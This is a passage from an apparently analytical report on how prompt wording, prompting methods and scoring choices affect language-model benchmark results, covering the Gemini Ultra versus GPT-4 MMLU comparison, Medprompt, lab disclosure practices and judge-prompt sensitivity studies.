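Researchers have drawn three different conclusions from such results. HELM's developers deliberately chose simple prompts. Aali and colleagues quote them as wanting to steer development "towards generic language interfaces" that need no "model-specific incantations". On this view, a model that fails because of a missing colon has a defect, and the score should reflect it. Using a single published prompt also leaves no prompts to choose between and costs the least to run.

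A single prompt tests for only one such defect, and which model does badly on it is partly chance. Suppose the effect of a prompt on a model's score has a standard deviation of 5 points and is independent from model to model. The gap between two models then has a standard deviation of about 7 points across prompts. Averaging over ten prompts reduces this to about 2 points, and averaging over 100 to less than 1. Averaging over many tasks helps in the same way if a model does best with different prompts on different tasks. This is probably why the best model on MMLU and the overall order on HELM stayed the same while the results on single subjects and benchmarks changed. Using one prompt per task is therefore much less risky for a ranking over dozens of tasks than for a claim about one of them.

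The main argument for averaging over many prompts is that the accidents of individual wordings cancel out. Mizrahi and colleagues think this average should be standard practice when presenting a new model. Averaging also avoids selection bias and requires no labels. But someone has to choose the prompts. Falcon's 17% on the rhyming task is an average over GPT-3.5's paraphrases, and a pool written by people who had seen Falcon's output would have given a different number. Maia Polo and colleagues call the choice of the pool the key remaining challenge, though each prompt matters less when there are many.

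A company building a product has little use for the average score across templates, because it will choose just one. It needs to know how well each model does with a template chosen for that model. Voronov and colleagues accept this approach as an alternative to averaging, since a shared template underrates the models it doesn't suit. If the template is chosen on data kept separate from the test set, the score is a fair estimate of how the model will perform in the product.

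Ranking models publicly by their scores on their best prompts is harder to defend, because those scores depend on how long and how well somebody searched for the prompts. Models whose developers search harder will look better. Aali and colleagues warn that their findings could encourage this kind of gaming unless leaderboards standardise the prompts or report the search budgets. The search also needs labels, so the result is not strictly zero-shot.

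For a zero-shot comparison on a single task, the average over a published pool is the most reliable of the three, especially when the models' scores are close. Researchers can also report a held-out best score alongside it, as in the second column of the FLAN paper, as long as they state how many prompts and labelled questions they used to find it.

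## Gemini Ultra against GPT-4 and how laboratories report their prompts

When Google announced its Gemini models in December 2023, it compared the largest, Gemini Ultra, with OpenAI's GPT-4 on unequal terms. Pichai and Hassabis (2023) reported in *Introducing Gemini* that Gemini Ultra scored 90.0% on MMLU and was the first model to outperform human experts, whose score MMLU's creators put at 89.8%. A Google product page listed this result next to 86.4% for GPT-4, with a note that the prompting techniques differed. The technical report, *Gemini* (2023), explains how the techniques differed.

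### Thirty-two chains of reasoning against five examples

GPT-4 scored 86.4% with a five-shot prompt, which includes five solved questions, and answered without writing out any reasoning. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI used few-shot prompts for all of GPT-4's benchmarks.

Gemini Ultra's score came from a method that Google calls uncertainty-routed chain of thought:

1. The model answers each question 32 times and writes out its reasoning each time. Random sampling makes the 32 chains of reasoning differ.
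2. A program finds the most common answer and the share of chains that reached it.
3. If the share is above a threshold, the program accepts that answer.
4. If not, the program ignores the chains and takes the answer that the model finds most likely without any written reasoning.

With a threshold of 60%, for example, the program would accept answer B if 24 of the 32 chains (75%) chose it. If only 14 (44%) did, it would use the model's direct answer, which could be different. Google set the threshold separately for each model, using validation questions.

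Google also ran GPT-4 through OpenAI's API with 32 chains, so *Gemini* contains all four combinations of model and method:

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-shot prompt | 83.7% | 86.4% (OpenAI's figure) | GPT-4 by 2.7 points |
| 32 chains of reasoning | 90.04% | 87.29% | Gemini Ultra by 2.75 points |

Each model has the higher score in one row. The product page compared Ultra's better score with GPT-4's worse one, for a lead of 3.6 points, and left out GPT-4's 87.29%. Luck can't explain gaps of this size, because a score on MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions has a standard deviation of less than 0.3 points. But Ultra led the human experts by only 0.24 points, or about 34 questions.

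An appendix shows where the extra points came from. All these scores are from Google's own runs:

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely answer, no reasoning | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| Majority of 32 chains | 85.0% | about 87.3% |
| Majority if above the threshold, otherwise the most likely answer | 90.0% | 87.3% |

Ultra leads GPT-4 only with the method that Google's team invented. GPT-4 did just as well with a plain majority vote as with that method. For Ultra, the threshold added five points, which is a lot for a rule that replaces the majority vote with a direct answer only where the chains disagree. If they disagreed on a fifth of the questions, Ultra's direct answers to those questions must have been right 25 points more often than the majority vote. Google's explanation is that written reasoning can make answers worse when a model is inconsistent. Outsiders couldn't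 check this at the time, because Google did not plan a wider release of Ultra until the following year.

The 90.04% is probably an accurate score for the whole procedure. Google chose the threshold on validation data, which added no selection bias. The report doesn't identify the questions used to compare the three methods, but with so many questions and a five-point lead for the winner, luck would have added almost nothing. The gain is search gain, and the problem is comparing the resulting score with a rival's score from a simple prompt.

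Unequal methods also affect the comparison on GSM8K. Ultra's 94.4% came from a majority vote over 32 answers. According to the report's text, GPT-4's 92.0% came from the same technique, but the report's table lists fine-tuning and a five-shot prompt with reasoning for that score. On four other text benchmarks, Google ran GPT-4 itself and gave both models the same number of examples, or none. Ultra led on those by 0.3 to 1.0 points.

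None of the MMLU scores is zero-shot. The five-shot prompts contained solved examples, and the original chain-of-thought method, which the report cites for the 32 chains, also uses them. Google also needed labelled questions to set the threshold.

### Microsoft's reply with Medprompt

Six days after Google's announcement, Microsoft, which had invested heavily in OpenAI, reported a score of 90.10% for GPT-4. Microsoft's *Steering at the Frontier* (2023) describes how its researchers got there by extending Medprompt, a method they had published in November for medical exam questions. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, combined three techniques:

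1. **Reasoning written by the model.** GPT-4 answers every question in a training set and writes out its reasoning. A program keeps only the cases in which the answer matches the label.
2. **Examples chosen for each question.** The program finds the five stored questions most similar to the test question and puts them in the prompt with their reasoning.
3. **A vote over shuffled options.** GPT-4 answers five times, with the answer options in a different order each time, and the most common answer wins.

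Medprompt raised GPT-4's accuracy on MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, from 81.4% with five fixed examples to 90.2%. It is further from zero-shot than a five-shot prompt is, because it draws on a whole labelled training set.

#### The hidden fifth of the questions

Nori and colleagues treated the prompting strategy as a setting that can overfit the test questions. Before they began, they set aside a random 20% of each of their nine datasets and did not look at it until the final test. Medprompt averaged 90.6% on the questions they had worked with and 91.3% on the hidden ones, and it scored higher on the hidden part in six of the nine datasets.

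These results show no sign of selection bias, but the check is rough. The hidden part of PubMedQA, a set of questions about research abstracts, has only 100 questions, so a score of 82% has a standard deviation of almost 4 points. Averaging over nine datasets reduces this noise, but the check could still have missed an inflation of about a point. Eight other datasets, on subjects such as law, accounting and nursing, provide stronger evidence that the gain was real. Medprompt beat a zero-shot prompt by 7.3 points on those datasets, compared with 7.1 on the medical ones.

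This study's comparison with rival models was also unequal, but it favoured the rivals. The scores for Med-PaLM 2, Google's medical model, came from the best of several strategies for each dataset, whereas GPT-4 used Medprompt throughout. GPT-4 tied with Med-PaLM 2 at 95.2% on professional medicine, although Nori and colleagues claim that it outperformed all other models on every dataset. Its lead on PubMedQA was 0.2 points, or one question out of 500.

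#### From 89.1% to 90.10%

On the whole of MMLU, the original Medprompt gave GPT-4 89.1%, and using 20 votes instead of five raised this to 89.56%. A further version, Medprompt+, scored 90.10%, and Microsoft's guide *promptbase* describes what changed. The researchers noticed that GPT-4 was doing relatively badly on certain MMLU topics and suspected that long reasoning didn't help with simple factual questions, so they added ten short few-shot prompts that ask for the answer directly. For each question, GPT-4 first judged whether it needed a scratch pad to write out its reasoning. The answers with reasoning got twice their usual weight in the vote if it did, and half their usual weight if it didn't.

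The guide doesn't mention testing this step on held-out questions, although the researchers had designed it after looking at MMLU results. Microsoft's lead over Google was 0.06 points, or about eight questions. If the team had tried ten equally good variants, with a correlation of 0.6 between their errors, picking the best would have added about 0.25 points. That is more than Microsoft's lead, so the two scores are a tie. At first, outsiders couldn't reproduce Microsoft's score because Medprompt+ needed confidence values that OpenAI's API did not yet provide to the public.

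Prompting may not explain the whole rise from 86.4%. The chart in Microsoft's post attributes every GPT-4 score to GPT-4-1106, a version from November 2023. That can't be right for the 86.4%, which OpenAI had published in March. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Microsoft reported 68.4% with a zero-shot prompt, while Google had measured 52.9% with four examples. A newer version of GPT-4 could account for much of that difference.

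Microsoft's researchers say all of this work took only a couple of days. If so little work can erase a lead that a rival presented as a milestone, the lead depended heavily on the effort put into each model's prompt. The winner between Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 changes with the prompting method, whereas FLAN's lead over GPT-3 hardly depended on the choice of prompt.

### What laboratories disclose in 2026

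Prompting tricks of this kind soon became less important. Microsoft's study *From Medprompt to o1* found that OpenAI's o1-preview, a model trained to reason before answering, did much better on medical questions without special prompting than GPT-4 did with Medprompt. o1-preview scored lower when the prompt included solved examples. A reader of a current results table therefore also needs to know how long each model could reason, how many attempts it had and what software it used.

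Google's *Model Evaluation* for Gemini 3 Deep Think, a 2026 model, now states that scores are pass@1 unless otherwise specified, so only the first answer to each question counts. Google uses the default sampling settings and averages several trials on smaller benchmarks to reduce noise. A 2025 results table from Google DeepMind had already separated "single attempt" scores, which allow no majority voting, from "multiple attempts" scores. Ultra's 90.04% would have needed the "multiple attempts" label under that rule.

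By default, Google copies rival models' scores from the companies that made them. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, it used results at the highest reasoning setting where the makers had published them, and the best available results otherwise. A company has an incentive to choose a good prompt for its own model, so copying its score keeps the model from being judged on a carelessly chosen prompt. But copying can put scores from different prompts and settings in the same row of a table. Rerunning the rival model makes the conditions equal, but the tester may run it badly. Google's own run of GPT-4 on MMLU without reasoning gave 84.2%, 2.2 points below OpenAI's published score.

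The practice varies even within one document. Google's *Model Evaluation* (May 2026) for Gemini 3.5 Flash gives the source of the scores for each benchmark. Google ran every model itself on a test of very long texts and published the questions. For ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, it took verified scores from the organisers' leaderboard.

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It disclosed that it had first run two cybersecurity tests without the safeguards it uses in its products. Astra scored 100% on one of them, ExploitBench. That score helps in judging how dangerous the model could be, but ordinary customers may not get the same performance. On BenchCAD, a test of reconstructing engineering designs from images, Astra scored 95.9% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 84.3%. According to Vellum, a company that sells tools for AI developers, OpenAI noted that it had used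 modified settings for the Claude runs. Those settings may account for some of the 11.6-point gap.

Anthropic reported standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points per model on Terminal-Bench-Science, in which a model carries out scientific investigations on a computer. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% and its predecessor, Fable 5, scored 24.7%, a difference far too large to be noise. Vellum compared Anthropic's set-up with the public leaderboard's. Another Claude model, Opus 5, scored 29.0% in Anthropic's test and 30.0% on the leaderboard, so the choice of set-up made no clear difference for that model.

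Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own tests, says that people who run benchmarks often don't report the prompt or the temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are.

### One protocol for every model

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, avoids much of this by running all of them itself. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 of its index, which combines nine evaluations of office work, coding, science and general knowledge:

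| Choice | Rule |
|---|---|
| Prompt | The same instructions for every model, without solved examples |
| Disclosure | Prompt templates and grading criteria are public |
| Attempts | Generally pass@1, averaged over one to five runs per question |
| Temperature | 0 for ordinary models, 0.6 for reasoning models |
| Length of reply | Up to 16,384 tokens for ordinary models, the maker's maximum for reasoning models |
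| Technical failures | Up to 30 retries |

Unlike the MMLU comparison of 2023, these tests are zero-shot in the ordinary sense, and no model gets a prompt of its own.

The conditions vary somewhat between models. Artificial Analysis uses a different temperature if a laboratory recommends one, and in some tests only models that accept images receive the pictures. Repeated runs also can't remove the uncertainty that comes from having few tasks. Terminal-Bench 4.0, which makes up a tenth of the index, has 66 tasks, so a score near 50% can still have a standard deviation of up to about 6 points.

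The protocol also changes over time. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the models that grade some of the answers, and scores rose slightly even though the tested models had not changed. Scores from different versions of the index are therefore not strictly comparable.

On the version of the Artificial Analysis index used in September, Astra scored 61.2, behind three Claude models, with Fable 5.1 first at 65.7. In OpenAI's announcement, Astra had beaten Fable 5.1 on benchmarks such as BenchCAD and AutomationBench, a test of office tasks across several apps. This doesn't show that OpenAI's prompts favoured Astra, because the index covers a different mix of tests. The current index includes AutomationBench, but the scores may not be comparable with OpenAI's, because Artificial Analysis uses 657 private tasks and gives no credit for a task if the model breaks one of its safety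 rules.

#### How far self-reported scores can be trusted

Epoch AI has compared the scores companies report on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, with its own measurements, which it usually averages over 16 runs. For models released between 2023 and 2025, it found that most companies' figures agreed closely with its own and that systematic overstatement was rare. One exception was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for which Anthropic reported 65% and Epoch AI measured 55%, give or take 3 points. Epoch AI attributes the difference to evaluation settings, but without the original prompt and temperature it can't say which ones.

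Agreement on such a simple test may not predict agreement on more complicated ones. Epoch AI found that four widely used testing programs each had a different prompt for GPQA Diamond, with temperatures ranging from 0 to 1. OpenAI's program also varies the introductory message by model, with a long one for certain Claude models. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with one of OpenAI's open models, the scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that could be noise on a test of 198 questions.

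The differences are larger when a model works as an agent, because its score also depends on the software that gives it tools and instructions. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real programs, changing this software changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. Epoch AI warns that adapting the software to each model risks tuning it to the test. It recommends using a standard version to compare models, and leading products such as Claude Code to measure what the best systems can do. The choice is similar to that between a fixed and a tuned prompt, but agent software has more settings to tune.

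A shared protocol also can't help if the tester doesn't know which model is answering. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards passed some requests to a less capable model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that this prevented several independent organisations from fully evaluating Fable 5. On the coding benchmark ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%.

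## Whether newer models still depend on the wording of the prompt

The choice of prompt would matter much less if models gave the same answers whatever the wording. Most of the largest effects described so far, such as Falcon's fall from 81% to 19%, come from models that are several years old. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the effect came from scoring errors. They say the models often gave the right answer under every prompt, but the scoring program failed to recognise it under some of them.

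### Right answers marked wrong

Hua and colleagues tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Gemma 2 and Ministral) and three commercial ones (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). They used three multiple-choice benchmarks (ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA and GPQA Diamond) and three that required free answers: NarrativeQA (questions about novels and film scripts), MATH (competition problems) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). For each benchmark, they used 12 prompt templates produced with GPT-4o.

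Most of the answers were scored in two ways. The conventional method compares the probabilities of the options on multiple-choice questions, and on NarrativeQA it counts the words that the reply shares with the reference answer. The other method gives Gemini 2.0 Flash the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, and has it judge whether the reply matches the correct answer.

Counting matching words can penalize a correct answer, even on a trivial question. If the reference is "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years", only one of the two words matches, so the reply scores 0.5 instead of 1. A template that happens to elicit digits would score 1 for the same knowledge. Comparing the probabilities of the option letters probably has a similar weakness. One template has the model reply "I have chosen option [choice]", and others number the options. The natural next word is then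 no longer a bare letter, so the letters' probabilities may be a poor guide to the answer the model would give.

With conventional scoring, Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25%, which is what guessing would achieve, to 90%. The standard deviation across the 12 templates was 28 points. With the judge it was 0.5 points. ARC-Challenge has 1,172 test questions, so 12 equally good templates would differ by about that much through luck alone, if their errors had a correlation of 0.6. (Hua and colleagues also give a range of 17 points for the judge's scores, but 12 scores that far apart would have a standard deviation of at least 3.5 points. A range of 1.7 would fit.)

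The rankings of the models also became more consistent. Hua and colleagues measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which, like Kendall's tau, is 1 for identical rankings and -1 for reversed ones:

| Benchmark | Models compared | Conventional scoring | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 open | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 open | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 open | 0.15 | 0.50 |
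| NarrativeQA | Llama 3.1 and 3 commercial | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | all 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

On MATH the judge made no difference, because the conventional program already checks whether two expressions are mathematically equal. The scorer therefore doesn't have to be a language model, as long as it recognises equivalent answers. On GPQA Diamond, the judge's rankings of the four open models still agreed only moderately. Adding the three commercial models raises the agreement from 0.50 to 0.90, which suggests that the small models' scores on the 198 hard questions were too close for a stable order.

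Results from two older models show that the scoring method explains more here than progress in the models. Llama 2 7B averaged 37% with conventional scoring and 56% with the judge, and the standard deviation across prompts fell from 14.1 to 1.8 points. By Hu and Tang's formula, the best of 12 such prompts would beat the average by about 23 points with conventional scoring and about 3 with the judge. Most of the gain from a prompt search on this model would therefore have come from finding wording that suits the conventional scoring program.

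Hua and colleagues also had three students mark replies by hand, covering 50 questions and one model per benchmark. On 73% of the questions, the model was right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12. On GPQA Diamond the share was 52%, so on nearly half of those questions the model was right under some templates and wrong under others. The averages are stable because these changes mostly cancel out. The large swings in benchmark scores can fairly be called an "artifact", but a user who rewords a single question can still get a different answer.

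Better scoring doesn't remove every large effect of prompt format on benchmark scores. In Sclar and colleagues' colon example, the two formats were still 28 points apart when the model was scored on its written answer. Some formatting failures also matter in practice, since software that reads a model's reply may be as rigid as a benchmark's parser.

### The judge's own prompt

Hua and colleagues had left open how much a judge's verdicts depend on the wording of its own prompt. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) took up this question in *JudgeSense*. They gave 25 judges 880 items, each with two versions of the instruction, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", both answered yes or no. Because a judge sometimes disagrees with itself on an identical prompt, they also repeated each version unchanged and subtracted that noise.

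Rewording lowered agreement by 18.1 percentage points when the judge rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5. The loss was 5.7 points on factual statements, 4.5 points for choosing the better of two replies, and 3.4 points for choosing the more relevant of two passages. More than half of the loss on coherence disappeared when Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the five grades to high and low. Hua and colleagues' judge had an easier task than any of these because it could compare each reply with the correct answer, so its verdicts probably depend less on wording.

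The most stable judge was a new model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, which lost 1.6 points on factual statements, while an older Gemini Flash lost 10.0. But Llama 4 Scout, also fairly recent, was the least stable of the 16 judges with usable results on all four tasks. The study includes no OpenAI models.

Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked whether such changes can alter a ranking. They had judges score the answers of four models (GPT-4o, gpt-oss-120B, Kimi K2.5 and a Qwen3.6 model) with an original prompt and four paraphrases, using 100 samples per task:

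| What the judge assessed | Mean tau between rankings | Rank positions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Replies in everyday dialogue (DailyDialog) | 1.00 | 0% |
| Replies in dialogue about set topics (Topical-Chat) | 0.83 | 10% |
| Replies in dialogue with personas | 0.80 | 10% |
| Quality of summaries (SummEval) | 0.64 | 40% |
| Correctness of answers (SQuAD v2) | 0.18 | 43.3% |

With four models, a tau of 0.18 means that two judge prompts disagreed on the order of about 2.5 of the six pairs of models on average, compared with three for random rankings. The Qwen model ranked anywhere from first to last, depending on the judge prompt. Surprisingly, the most objective task had the least agreement, possibly because all four models answer SQuAD questions about equally well. Subasic and colleagues don't report the models' scores, so readers can't check this.

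The judge's agreement with human ratings hardly depended on its prompt. On three datasets, the best prompt's correlation with human scores was at most 0.02 above the original prompt's, at 0.44 to 0.49. Because the judge made different mistakes with different prompts, averaging its verdicts from the five prompts raised the correlation to 0.54 or 0.55, although Subasic and colleagues acknowledge that judging repeatedly with a single prompt might also have helped.

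Other tests found steadier rankings. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) compared six models under 12 judge prompts and found a mean rank correlation (tau) of 0.89. The reversals occurred mainly among four models with similar safety levels, while the safest and least safe models kept their places. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), GPT-4.1 judged replies on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard under eight sets of instructions. Only 162 of 496 verdicts were the same under all eight, yet overall scores could remain close. Nearly tied models can change places even when the prompt stays the same. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), two Llama models swapped places in 4 of 10 identical reruns of one judge, though the model in first place never changed.

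A researcher can therefore also choose the judge's prompt after seeing the results. Someone who tries five judge prompts and keeps the one under which a new model ranks first has selected on the test data, even if the model was tested with only one prompt.

### Leading models

The clearest evidence on reasoning models comes from a law school admission test. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight of them with three very different prompts. The first simply asked for the answer. The second cast the model as an LSAT instructor and prescribed a method for eliminating wrong options. The third allowed only the letter of the answer. These are results for six of the models on 1,037 questions from past tests:

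| Model | Plain question | Instructor | Letter only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 97.8% | 98.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2% | 61.7% | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 57.9% | 56.6% |

For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, Ku could rule out differences of 2 points or more between prompts. The two small models with the lowest scores had much more room to vary than a model that gets 98% right, but their accuracy also moved by no more than 1.5 points. That is within the noise, and Ku could not rule out a 2-point difference for them. The observed differences were probably small because all eight models reason before they answer, whatever the prompt. Switching the reasoning off, which was possible for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, lowered accuracy by up to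 8 points. The prompt still changed the order of two closely matched models, with Gemini 2.5 Pro ahead of Claude Opus 4 on the plain question and behind it on the instructor prompt.

Ku's results also show how much chance can raise a score on a short test. On the latest official test, which has 77 questions, the small Llama model scored 53.2%, 59.7% and 70.1% with the three prompts. Someone choosing the best prompt on that test would have reported 70.1% for a model that scores about 63% on the longer set. The perfect score in the paper's title comes from the same 77 questions. Kimi K2 Thinking got all of them right with one prompt and DeepSeek-R1 with two, so 3 of the 24 combinations of model and prompt were perfect. If every model were as accurate on the official test as on the longer set, and all questions were equally hard, chance would produce about three perfect results on average. The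 perfect scores therefore don't show that Kimi and DeepSeek are better at the LSAT than GPT-5, which missed one question with each prompt.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, found more sensitivity in leading models, but mostly to changes that nobody would make when choosing a prompt. They altered the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the meaning. The table shows how many points a model lost under the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over the benchmarks:

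| Model | Paraphrased question | Added quotation marks, spaces or line breaks | Typos and other damaged words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 5.7 | 0.8 | 9.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.9 | 6.7 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.5 | 5.4 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.6 | 16.5 | 8.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0 | 21.6 | 9.4 |

Damaged words lowered every model's score by a similar amount, but published benchmark prompts rarely contain many typos. Paraphrasing is the closest of the three changes to an ordinary choice between prompts, and every model in the table except GPT-5 lost less than a point to it. The small open models and the leading ones differ much more in how extra punctuation and spacing affect them. Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with as little reasoning as possible, which may be why it lost 5.7 points to paraphrasing here and almost nothing in Ku's test.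 But letting Claude Opus 4.5 write out its reasoning only reduced its average loss from three kinds of damaged words from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

Instructions about the form of the answer still mattered for the commercial models of 2024. In *Prompting Science Report 1* (2025), which repeated each question 100 times, removing such an instruction lowered GPT-4o's score by 8.6 points and GPT-4o mini's by 12.1. Polite and commanding prompts had clearly different effects on many individual questions, but the differences largely disappeared in the average. Hua and colleagues' hand-marked answers show the same pattern.

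### Small open models

Open models continue to show much larger effects. Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, searched for prompts that have nothing to do with the task. A language model wrote 24 instructions about matters such as tone, ritual or persona, and a filter rejected any that hinted at the subject. For mathematics, even the words "number" and "calculate" were forbidden. The search rewrote the five best candidates in each of three rounds and chose a winner on validation questions. These are average accuracies over seven benchmarks, on separate test questions:

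| Model | Let's think step by step | Prompt from a task-aware optimiser | Irrelevant prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 43.8% | 39.6% | 42.7% |
| Llama | 35.9% | 34.1% | 37.7% |
| OLMo | 49.4% | 58.1% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 59.8% | 68.0% | 73.2% |

The test questions played no part in the search, so the advantage of the irrelevant prompts is search gain and not selection bias. The advantage was largest for the largest model. On GSM8K, Qwen3.5 27B scored 54% with a standard prompt that asks for the general principle first, 83% with "Let's think step by step" and 92% with an irrelevant prompt. A model that scores 92% without any hint about mathematics can clearly solve most of the problems. The other prompts must therefore lower its score by changing its replies, perhaps by making them too long or by putting the answer where the scoring program misses it. Batorski and colleagues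 present the result as a new kind of prompt sensitivity, but some of it could be the scoring effect that Hua and colleagues described.

Among small models, size does not reliably predict stability across prompts. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compared ten open models with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters and found that model family was a better predictor than size. Two Qwen models varied by 3 and 10 points between their best and worst prompts on film reviews, while two Gemma models varied by 18 and 37 points on ARC-Challenge. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), two small models were considerably more sensitive than two larger ones by one measure. By another measure, the overall spread across templates, the order was reversed for the Qwen family.

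### Whether the best prompt stays the best

A prompt that scores best on one set of questions should also do well on others. Du, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, using three small open models and 20 handwritten prompts for each of two benchmarks, GSM8K and MMLU. They ranked the prompts on random samples of 50, 100 or 200 questions, drawing samples of each size with five random seeds. The models always gave their most probable reply, so a new seed changed only the questions.

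| Model and benchmark | Rank correlation with 50 questions | With 200 questions | Different winners in five draws of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 0.67 | 0.88 | 3 |
| Mistral 7B, MMLU | 0.28 | 0.60 | 5 |
| Phi-3 mini, GSM8K | 0.76 | 0.91 | 3 |
| Phi-3 mini, MMLU | 0.48 | 0.82 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 0.46 | 0.67 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU | 0.56 | 0.86 | 4 |

Prompt rankings agreed fairly well overall across draws of 200 questions, because bad prompts did badly in every draw, but the top of the ranking kept changing. For Mistral on MMLU, a different prompt ranked first in each of the five draws.

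It does little harm if the winning prompt changes from draw to draw, as long as the leading prompts are equally good. Du and colleagues tested this by picking a prompt by its average score on four draws and scoring it on the fifth. With 200 questions per draw, Phi-3 mini's accuracy on MMLU had a standard deviation of 3.8 points over the five tests, close to the 3.3 points expected from drawing different questions. For Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, the standard deviation was 15.8 points, so the prompts picked must have differed widely in quality. Du and colleagues also tried subtracting a penalty for erratic scores before choosing. Across the 18 combinations of model, benchmark and number of questions, this helped in six, hurt in four and made no difference in eight, much like the cautious rule that Perez and colleagues had tried.

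As models become less sensitive to wording, the inflation from choosing a prompt shrinks, and a larger share of it is selection bias. In the earlier example of 20 prompts on 500 questions, nearly all of the winner's 9.6-point lead was search gain when the prompts' true accuracies had a standard deviation of five points. With a standard deviation of half a point, Hu and Tang's formula gives a lead of only 2.6 points, of which 2.3 are selection bias. Scoring the winner on held-out questions therefore removes nearly all of the inflation for a robust model, but only a small part for a model that is sensitive to wording.

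How much luck still inflates the score depends mainly on the test. At 98% accuracy on Ku's 1,037 questions, the best of 20 equally good prompts would score only about half a point too high. On a test with 66 tasks, such as Terminal-Bench 4.0, a model near 50% could gain about 7 points from choosing the best prompt after one run of each, even if wording made no difference to its true accuracy. Many benchmarks for current agents are closer to the second case.

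### Small effects in a crowded ranking

A point or two can matter a great deal in a comparison with rivals. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *MÖVE*, a German benchmark for choosing language models in public administration, measured how much its rankings depend on the prompt. They took 15 of the benchmark's 39 models, with sizes from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and had them summarise 850 EU legal documents with three prompts. One was generic, the second was the benchmark's own and described the role and the subject area, and the third specified four sections for the summary. (The paper quotes the generic prompt as "Translate the following text", presumably a slip for "Summarise".)

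On an overall score from 0 to 1, the three prompts averaged 0.673, 0.681 and 0.694. A typical model's score varied by 0.034 between its best and worst prompt, or 14% of the 0.242 gap between the best and worst models. The mean tau between the rankings was still only 0.68, and one model moved seven places, because the fifteen models were on average just 0.017 apart. At that spacing, a shift of 0.034 is enough to pass two neighbours, and more in the middle of the table, where the models are closest. The top and bottom groups stayed apart with every prompt.

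The prompts in this test set slightly different tasks, since the third reveals the structure of the reference summaries. Paraphrases would probably have changed the scores less. But Dalerci and colleagues also found that many neighbouring models are indistinguishable even with a fixed prompt. On the full benchmark, the confidence intervals of adjacent models overlapped in 82% of cases for summaries and 95% for question answering, where 16 models shared the top tier. They recommend reading the ranking as a set of broad tiers.

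Romanou and colleagues likewise found that a single change to the questions altered the order of their six open models in 63% of cases. This figure counts any change in order, even a swap between two neighbouring models. The rank correlations in the zero-shot tests are a better measure of the disruption, and they ranged from 0.63 for some added characters to 0.91 for the mildest changes.

The distortion is worst when models are treated unequally. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examined six embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a program can search or compare them. When one model got its best prompt and the others got their worst, each of the six reached first place or came close. When the other models kept their published scores, the larger models gained far less from their best prompt. Most of the change in ranking therefore came from giving the other models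 poor prompts, and a researcher can give a new model this kind of advantage without tuning its prompt.
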